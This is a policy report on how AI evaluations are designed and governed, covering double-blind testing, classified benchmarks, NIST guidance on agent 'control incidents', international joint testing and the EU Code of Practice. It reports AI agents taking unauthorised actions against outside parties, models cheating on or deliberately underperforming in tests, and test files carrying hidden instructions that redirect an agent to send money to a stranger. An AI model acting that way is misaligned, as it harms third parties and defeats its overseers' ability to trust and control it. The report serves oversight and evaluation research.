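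In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts to try to get harmful content relevant to Singapore from the model. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The encryption used in the test slows the processor by less than 5%.

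The evaluators still had to trust some companies. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this test Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' protection depended heavily on the manufacturer being honest and the chip having no flaws. They could have reduced that dependence by using another company's cloud. Flash-Lite is also a small model. A larger one might need many processors, and the paper on the 2024 experiment warns that the timing of messages between those processors could reveal secrets.

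An enclave can also hide mistakes. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator receives aggregate scores. Those scores alone would not reveal the kind of cheating that METR found, or a correct answer that the scoring software had rejected. The evaluator should therefore be able to read the answers, which it can do without showing them to the developer. It also needs to confirm that the company has uploaded the model it sells, perhaps by comparing the answers with those from the public service.

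In March 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for such secrecy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that governments could use such evaluations for hacking tests.

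### Publishing the method without the questions

A tester can keep the questions private and publish everything else. Epoch does much of this for FrontierMath. It publishes 12 sample problems, its instructions to the model, the code it uses and the limits on each attempt. A model may use up to a million tokens and run programs, but its final answer must run within 30 seconds. Epoch also reports how many problems it has corrected or removed.

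With this information, outsiders can notice an unfair harness or a strange scoring rule. They can't find a wrong answer to a question they haven't seen. The approaches therefore catch different errors:

| Approach | Training on the answers | Wrong questions or answers | Misleading harness or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whole test | Poor protection | Anyone can find them | Anyone can find it |
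| An outside body holds the questions | Good, if the developer keeps no copies | Only the holder can find them | Only if the holder publishes its method |
| NIST's testbed | Good | Depends on NIST and the data's owner | Same rules for every model |
| Secure enclave | Very good | Depends on the evaluator | Both sides can inspect most of the code |
| Publish only the method | Depends on who holds the questions | Samples may reveal some | Outsiders can find much of it |

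No approach reliably detects cheating during a test unless someone reads what the model did. An important test should probably combine several approaches, with an outside body holding the questions, publishing the method and letting independent experts check a sample.

### Making a classified benchmark trustworthy

An enclave could help an intelligence agency test a model without showing its questions to the developer or copying the developer's weights. But outsiders would still not know whether the questions were good. The easiest way to improve the government's classified hacking benchmark would be to publish its method. Officials could disclose what tools a model gets, how many attempts it has, how much computing it may use and how they score cheating, without revealing the questions. Astra's two scores and METR's three estimates show how much these choices can matter.

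Experts with security clearances who had no part in writing the test should also check a random sample of the questions. The sample can be small. If 42% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, as in the first version of FrontierMath, the chance of drawing 12 sound ones in a row would be about 0.15%. If the experts checked 60 and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the questions were faulty, and they could safely publish that figure. The checks would have to be thorough, though, because FrontierMath's first reviewers were experts too.

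The agency could also release old questions. A test question about a software flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the software company has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the fix. Outsiders could then try the question and see whether the government had scored it properly. They would find some mistakes too late to help a developer whose model the test had wrongly flagged, but the agency would know that someone would eventually check its work. It would have to keep a few questions secret for longer because they would reveal how its own hackers operate.

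## How companies and agencies write tests and guidance together

The American testing centre, CAISI, develops tests and guidance with individual organisations through research agreements, and its parent agency, NIST, does so through a consortium with hundreds of members. Companies also cooperate without the government through the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only developers of advanced models, and MLCommons, where they build benchmarks with academics.

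| Channel | Who writes | Who comments | Who can refuse | What the public sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agreement | CAISSI and its partner | Anyone the two invite | Either side | Whatever the two release | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark |
| NIST consortium | NIST staff and task groups | Member organisations | NIST can reject applicants; members can decline to help | Finished guidance, but few details of the discussions | Comments on ten practices for test incidents |
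| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum's staff and member companies | Mainly member companies | Any member | Selected reports | A report on testing for dangerous capabilities |
| MLCommons | Working groups from companies and universities | Members and invited experts | Developers can stay out | Methods, grades and some prompts | AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark |

The research agreements are separate from the agreements that let CAISI test unreleased models. Under federal law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and other resources to joint research with a company, but not money. It can also keep some of the results confidential for up to five years.

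A presentation by NIST (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND, Scale AI and two universities among the centre's partners. Its agreements with them give the centre access to private benchmarks and company data, and allow it to share benchmarks it has improved. A small agency can therefore use far more tests than it could write alone.

### DualChem

Scale AI's agreement produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. Scale had asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts assembled the 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. FedScoop reports that Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, worked on the project with the centre's staff.

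The questions in DualChem are realistic and ambiguous, whereas existing benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Sehwag gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that someone could use to make a good material or a bad one. A model can't handle such questions well just by refusing anything that sounds sinister.

Scale tested about 30 models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain most of the gap between those scores.

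The models were much worse at deciding when to answer. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. An overall refusal rate would hide this problem, because a model that refused a random fifth of the questions would have the same rate as one that refused the most dangerous fifth. Random refusals would frustrate honest chemists and do little to prevent misuse.

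A hacking benchmark published the following month had a similar result. *CyberDualEval* (2026), written partly by employees of the company depthfirst, contains 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. Each has three phases: analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and building a working attack. The paper scores each answer by how much the answer reduces an attacker's remaining work. It found that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. The weakness probably isn't limited to Scale's questions, since different people found it in another subject.

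DualChem provides less evidence about how much a model helps a novice, which also interested Sehwag. Correct answers may help a novice very little if the same information is easy to find online, or if the hard part is the laboratory work. Measuring how much a model helps would take an uplift study.

### Scale AI's interest in the results

Scale sells testing services to governments and companies, so it can profit if officials decide they need more tests. Max Fenkell, who leads its policy work, called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and said Scale could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. He also said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

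Scale has another conflict of interest. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A partner partly owned by one developer is not an ideal author for tests that the government will use on all developers, though there is no sign that Scale wrote DualChem to favour Meta's models.

According to Fenkell, DualChem is a held-out test, so most outsiders can't check the questions. Scale's reviewers may have done a good job, but the company also wrote SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and OpenAI found faults in about 30% of its tasks. If 30% of DualChem's official answers were wrong, a perfect chemist would score only about 70%, barely above the best model's score. Nobody has shown that DualChem has that many errors. CAISSI could settle this by having independent chemists check a sample.

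### The NIST consortium

NIST set up its consortium in 2024 to help its AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and measurement methods. The consortium grew from about 200 organisations to more than 280, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and broadened its purpose to include promoting the use of AI.

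Any organisation with useful expertise, products, data or models can apply, including foreign ones, but individuals can't. NIST vets the applicants, and each member signs a research agreement that names every person who will take part. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, describe six task groups:

- one writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies;
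- one develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI;
- one identifies gaps in the methods of evaluation;
- one studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and other weaknesses of language models, together with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence;
- one writes templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- one shares methods of measurement for chemical and biological security.

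The zero drafts could have the most lasting influence. If a standards body adopts much of a draft, its authors will have helped define "testing" in contracts and regulations around the world. The standards body can still change or reject the text, though its members may include some of the same companies.

Outsiders know little about how the consortium works. In May FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Members can't easily provide this information themselves. Their agreement allows them only one approved paragraph to describe the consortium in public, and they are supposed to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A non-profit that thought a company had weakened a draft would find it hard to say so publicly.

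### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Governments and non-profits can't be members. In 2025 the Forum published a report on how developers test models for capabilities that could threaten public safety, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious hacking attack. A new developer can learn what its larger competitors do from such a report, but the members decide which practices to reveal.

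The Forum's members also agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds that its model can do something dangerous, the others can test for it before anyone outside the Forum knows. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides with a part on the Forum, defines information sharing more broadly, as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The Forum's arrangement is useful, but it leaves researchers, governments and civil society dependent on what the companies choose to pass on.

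MLCommons has a broader membership and makes an actual test. It released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia worked on it with university researchers and others. It covers 12 kinds of harm, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Developers can practise on about 12,000 prompts, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 for the official test. Specially trained language models classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

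MLCommons grades most models by comparing them with a reference based on models that anyone can download. A model gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000. If 2% of the reference's answers were unsafe, a model could give unsafe answers to 3% of the prompts, or 360 out of 12,000, and still be "Good". A buyer can use the grades to compare chatbots, but "Good" means roughly average, which may not be safe enough for a hospital.

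### Incidents during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their permitted bounds in tests run by several developers, the security contractor Irregular and UK AISI. Every type of tester with a public record therefore had such failures. The NSA's record is unknown because its tests are secret. Moving a test from a company to a government institute may remove a conflict of interest, but the institute will still have to contain the agent.

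OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October. An executive at Mitiga, a cloud security company, reports this figure in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, but his own tally is over 80. He estimates about half the incidents affected someone outside the AI company involved, such as Hugging Face or the Australian agency that runs Medicare. Mitiga has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, and people may reasonably disagree about what counts as a separate incident.

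Work on federal guidance began before most of these disclosures. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to add AI to the government's advice on handling security incidents. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026, and on 16 October CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices came out five months after the workshop, compared with 20 months for DualChem.

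The three agencies wrote the text, and members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which works on monitoring and containing agents, commented on it. Task Group 8 was not among the groups that NIST listed in late July, so its members probably had less than three months to contribute. The agencies also drew on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The ten practices

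The agencies created the term "SI control incident", in which "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It means that an agent has taken significant actions, without instructions, that compromise the limits its operator set or a person's ability to oversee it. The AI system itself causes a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks a computer system. The AI may not attack a computer at all, but might send unauthorised messages to strangers or make a payment nobody approved.

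The agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker. If an agent testing one company's website breaks into another's without being told to, that is a control incident. If it breaks in because of a command that a criminal hid on a web page, the action counts as instructed. The distinction helps developers learn what their models do without instructions, though the second company suffers the same harm either way.

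| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give an agent only the access its task requires; begin only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, its harness, the computer and the network; try to fool the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve the model and its records; stop the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
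| Report | 8 to 10 | Tell the victims and the government; share details with the public where appropriate |

Some of the advice is demanding. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls frequently, and should have independent auditors assess those controls. When investigating a model, they should check important facts with people and with models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share its faults. This account of the practices comes from a National Law Review article by a lawyer who belongs to one of the consortium's task forces.

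Recovery is especially difficult when an incident happens during training, because penalising the model for its behaviour might only teach it to avoid detection. The agencies therefore advise developers to design recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. They don't have a proven method for doing this, and probably no one else does either.

The practices apply to government and independent testers as well as companies. Small evaluators may struggle to follow them because single-use computers, several layers of monitoring and outside audits are expensive. The agencies are mainly concerned with a category that The Vanguard USA reported as "high-risk, non-public systems", so a university that tests an ordinary chatbot can reasonably do less.

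### The influence of large companies

Joint drafting could allow large companies to write rules that suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. These companies can spare experts for meetings, and they have information that agencies need. *AI Incident Management* (2026), by Raunak of NIST and Cihon of CAISI, quotes the Action Plan's instruction to "partner with the AI and cybersecurity industries" when introducing the subject of the May workshop. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also had privileged access to a draft of the White House's voluntary testing framework that the public still can't read.

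Under one of the October practices, an organisation should start or resume a risky test only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This would suit a company that wanted to keep control, since those leaders may also be in a hurry to release the model. But if companies had taken over the process, they probably would not have advised themselves to hire outside auditors, tell their victims what happened and preserve evidence that the victims could use in court.

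Readers can't tell from the finished text what the agencies removed after hearing from Task Group 8. NIST could publish the group's comments and say which ones it accepted. Companies might be less frank about their failures if every comment became public, so NIST could withhold confidential details of incidents but still disclose who asked for which change. NIST already handles some guidance more openly. It has released drafts of its guidelines on the misuse of AI for anyone to criticise, and Princeton researchers were able to comment publicly on its draft guidance for benchmarks.

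Excluding the companies would also have drawbacks, because they run more of these agents than anyone else, and an agency that wrote the practices alone might have recommended controls that don't work. A more promising safeguard is to let agencies keep the final decision on the text and give other people a similar chance to object.

### The place of civil society

Consumer groups, civil liberties organisations and other non-profits have some access to this work. More than 400 people, including civil society representatives, attended the May workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop covered issues that affect ordinary organisations, such as what incident reporting terms an AI supplier's contract should include.

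Fewer outside groups can take part once drafting starts. NIST intended Task Group 8 for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An independent evaluator such as METR would fit that description, but a patients' group would not. Most of the organisations that agents affected in 2026 would not fit it either, because they were not training or testing agents.

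The executive at Mitiga thinks the practices neglect such victims. He says the advice on monitoring omits the accounts and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems, and that victims need their own records because an agent may interfere with the operator's records. His complaint is partly fair, but the agencies do tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incidents, which could help victims more directly.

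Some non-profits have technical knowledge. When NIST asked for advice on auditing and testing AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside examiners get enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The response addressed many of the issues that evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

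The best argument for a small drafting group is speed, because AI agents were already causing incidents and a long public consultation might have left testers without guidance for months. But a voluntary text is easy to revise, so the agencies could have published it in October and invited comments afterwards. NIST is planning a wider group to discuss AI incidents. If victims and non-profits can join on the same terms as developers, they will at least be able to influence the next version.

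### Voluntary guidance

The October practices are voluntary. Companies must still obey existing laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but the agencies can only ask them to report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. A developer might hesitate to send the NSA a detailed account of a new hacking technique, since the agency also breaks into networks.

Voluntary guidance can indirectly gain legal force. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers and the hospital sues for negligence, the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care. The hospital's lawyers could point out that the developer ignored a precaution three federal agencies had recommended. The lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark in such cases, and thinks the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. However, courts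 don't have to accept the practices or definitions, and the agencies say neither is legal guidance.

This prospect could make companies more careful but also more secretive. The same lawyer advises them to have lawyers direct some investigations, so that they can keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. A developer that followed her advice might preserve excellent evidence but publish very little of it.

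The delays in 2026 give reason to doubt that voluntary reporting is enough. According to Mitiga's executive, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A reporting deadline could have shortened the first two delays but not the third, because Anthropic could not have reported an incident it had not noticed. The October practices advise companies to give the public details "as early as feasible", which a company can interpret loosely. A bill in the Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

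## Agreeing on tests between countries

Developers sell the same models in many countries, so every government that wants its own test adds to their work. Executive Order 14409 gives the American government up to 30 days with a covered model. If all ten members of the international network of government institutes each took 30 days, one after another, they would delay a release by ten months. They could test at the same time, but the developer would have to give ten teams secure access and technical help.

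Governments can also make conflicting demands. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

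An opinion article published by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Its author holds a fellowship named after Google, which would benefit from fewer tests. But small countries also have reason to want common tests, because few can afford to build a simulated company network or hire enough experts to attack it. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares making AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests.

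Secret national tests make agreement harder, because one government can sensibly accept another's result only if it knows what the other tested and how. If the NSA decided that a model was not dangerous enough to be covered by its classified benchmark, French officials wouldn't know which attackers the agency had in mind or how many attempts it gave the model, so France would have to test the model again. The United States could show the benchmark to its closest intelligence allies, the Five Eyes, but six of the network's ten members are not in that group.

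### The international network

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects the narrower aim of improving testing methods. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having since set up their own institutes.

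The members agree on much of the basic method. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, including that testers should publish enough for others to repeat the work and report how uncertain their results are. But members and companies had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute later argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for sensitive material such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. The network finished its first guide in mid-2026, about 20 months after its founding, and plans further guidance on AI agents.

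It has also run three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In the second, Singapore tested the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise, although the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in 2026.

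### The July 2025 exercise

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which all ten members except the United States took part. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about how well particular models did, so the report does not name the models.

UK AISI led the hacking part, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute. They ran two downloadable models, E and F, on two public benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. Their version of Cybench was written by the American centre, which did not take part. To check that their set-ups matched, the institutes began with the same tools and the same limits of ten attempts at each puzzle and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time.

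| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model E solved about 68% of attempts on Intercode but 11% on Cybench; Model F solved 57% and 8% |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Model E did worse at high settings; Model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per puzzle, from five to ten | Little reduction in uncertainty |
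| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | Slightly lower success, though the models usually found a way around the loss |

The choice of benchmark mattered most. One country using Intercode and another using Cybench could reach very different conclusions about the same model, even if both ran their tests perfectly.

Identical settings did not always affect the models equally either. Model F had additional limits on its choice of words, which may explain why temperature affected it less. The report's analysis and detailed results indicate that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, although its closing summary names Model F.

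The institutes also learned to read what the agents had done. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle every time, and the evaluators found that an agent could not download a necessary file that was available through an ordinary browser. Signs of such problems appeared in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The models could sometimes have found another way to the answer, but the scores probably understate their ability.

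Singapore led the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models, A and B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Institutes translated the tasks and the simulated tools, and people judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%.

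Those scores are hard to compare between languages. With 156 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Some agents failed because a translator had changed a name in a task but not in the tool it referred to. Model B appeared safer in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information, but the Canadian evaluators suspected that it was merely worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

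The scoring method could also change the result. Two AI models judged the same behaviour that human judges had scored, and disagreed with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If one institute used human judges and another used an AI model, they might report different scores for identical behaviour.

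Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before a full test, setting the token limit high enough that more tokens wouldn't help, and checking that an agent has everything it needs to succeed. They also suggest reporting each kind of risk separately, because an agent that refuses a criminal has a different problem from one that fails to complete an innocent task.

Not every participant could carry out these recommendations alone. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this role. Either way, a country that helps write a test but can't repeat it has to trust the country that ran it.

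### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. No formal standard contained such protocols, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025, after about nine months of work.

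The Code's safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the Code must assess all four, even if their own rules leave one out. OpenAI, for example, signed three months after removing manipulation from its own framework.

Developers still choose the questions, but the Code sets conditions for their evaluations:

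- They must use the best current methods and draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could.
- They must look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.
- Their testers need suitable skills, computing power, access to the model and time. The Code suggests 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators have often had about a week.
- They must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the results and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

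Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers could use that exception often. The Code also calls for developers to give some outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

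Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request the source code and access to the model through the developer's online service or other technical means. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were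 on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has some practical experience for this work, as it was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests in the joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). It is unusual in the network because it can both run a test and help enforce the law when a model fails.

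But the Commission's powers depend on a developer offering its model in Europe. And if the United States barred foreigners from examining a model's code, its developer might be unable to obey both American and European rules. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). That may be true for models sold in Europe, but the Commission can't recall a model from the American market.

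### Formal standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, known together as ISO/IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Each country takes part through one national body, which may send experts from companies, universities or government. A full standard normally goes through these steps:

1. National bodies vote on whether to begin, and several must promise to supply experts.
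2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the group revises the text until they broadly agree.
4. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the group then makes technical changes, there is usually a final eight-week vote before publication.

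Agreeing on a standard often takes about three years. In that time a developer may release several generations of models, so a standard that named specific test questions would probably be out of date by the time it was published. NIST's "zero drafts" may speed up the early steps, but not the voting.

ISO/IEC's best-known documents on testing AI include general guidance on testing AI-based systems (TR 29119-11, 2020), measures of how well a program sorts items into categories (TS 4213, 2022) and mathematical methods for checking whether a neural network withstands small changes to its input (24029-2, 2023). A newer series, 42119, adapts software testing to AI, and ISO/IEC has been working on a part about red-teaming. None of these gives evaluators a ready-made test of whether a model can attack a company network or help make a biological weapon. The widely used standard 42001 covers how an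 organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures but shows little about what its models can do.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Their national members also comment and vote, but larger countries' votes count for more. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members must publish it nationally and withdraw any that conflict with it. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply another way, but it must prove that its way is good enough.

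The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed the deadline, and its first draft written for the request, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures. Most of this work concerns AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical care, so the finished standards would still leave a large gap for frontier models.

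### Speed, detail, openness and force

| | International network | EU Code of Practice | Formal standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three exercises in about eight months, but 20 months to the first guide | About nine months to draft | Often three years or more |
| Technical detail | High: settings, tasks and failures | Moderate: conditions for good evaluations, but no questions | Mostly general methods |
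| Openness | Publishes methods and results, sometimes without naming models | Public text; most evidence goes privately to the AI Office | National bodies vote; readers usually have to buy the finished text |
| Force | None | Voluntary, but backed by the AI Act's duties and fines | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them |

The routes work best together. The network can try a method and find its faults within months, and the Commission can expect developers to use it as part of the best current practice. Standards bodies can then standardize the parts that have stopped changing, such as what a report must contain. If standards bodies went first, they might spend three years agreeing on a method that no one had tried across several countries.

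British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, LBC reports. Countries would find it easier to agree on principles than on tests, but a company could not tell from a principle such as "test models thoroughly" whether the EU or the United States would accept British test results.

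### Shared mistakes

If every country uses the same test, any mistake in it affects them all. The wrong file name in the Intercode puzzle is a small example, because all three institutes used that benchmark. Different tests might protect countries better. Suppose each of three tests has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), compared with 20% if all three countries use one test. Real errors are rarely independent, since testers often borrow from the same public benchmarks, but even partly different tests would help. A single test would also give developers one target to train for.

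Countries can reduce this danger by sharing methods without using identical questions. They could agree on how to define an ability, report the number of attempts, count cheating and calculate uncertainty, while each country writes its own tasks. Sometimes the tasks have to differ. In the second joint exercise, a question testing whether models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work for Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, conclude that literal translation is not enough. For the third exercise, the translators of the Hindi tasks replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one.

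Scores are harder to compare when countries use different tasks, because one country's tasks may be easier. Examiners who set a new paper each year have the same problem, and often solve it by repeating a few questions. Institutes could give every model a small common set of tasks as well as their own, and use the common results to estimate how difficult each country's tasks are. They would need to replace the common tasks regularly in case models learned them. An agency with a secret benchmark could also run the common set and publish those scores. Other governments would then know whether it was getting similar results from the same models, though they would still have to trust the secret tasks without seeing them.

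## Proposals for deciding who sets the tests in the United States

Before other governments can accept American test results, someone has to decide which American body's results count, and members of Congress have begun to propose answers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly over who examines a model and whether its developer needs permission to release it.

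### The three bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It sorts developers by size, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish reports on it and tell the government about incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The strictest rules apply to developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to assess it continuously.

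King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says these organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. They would not necessarily write new tests, so the developer would keep much of its influence over the choice of tests but would have to persuade them that the choice was sensible.

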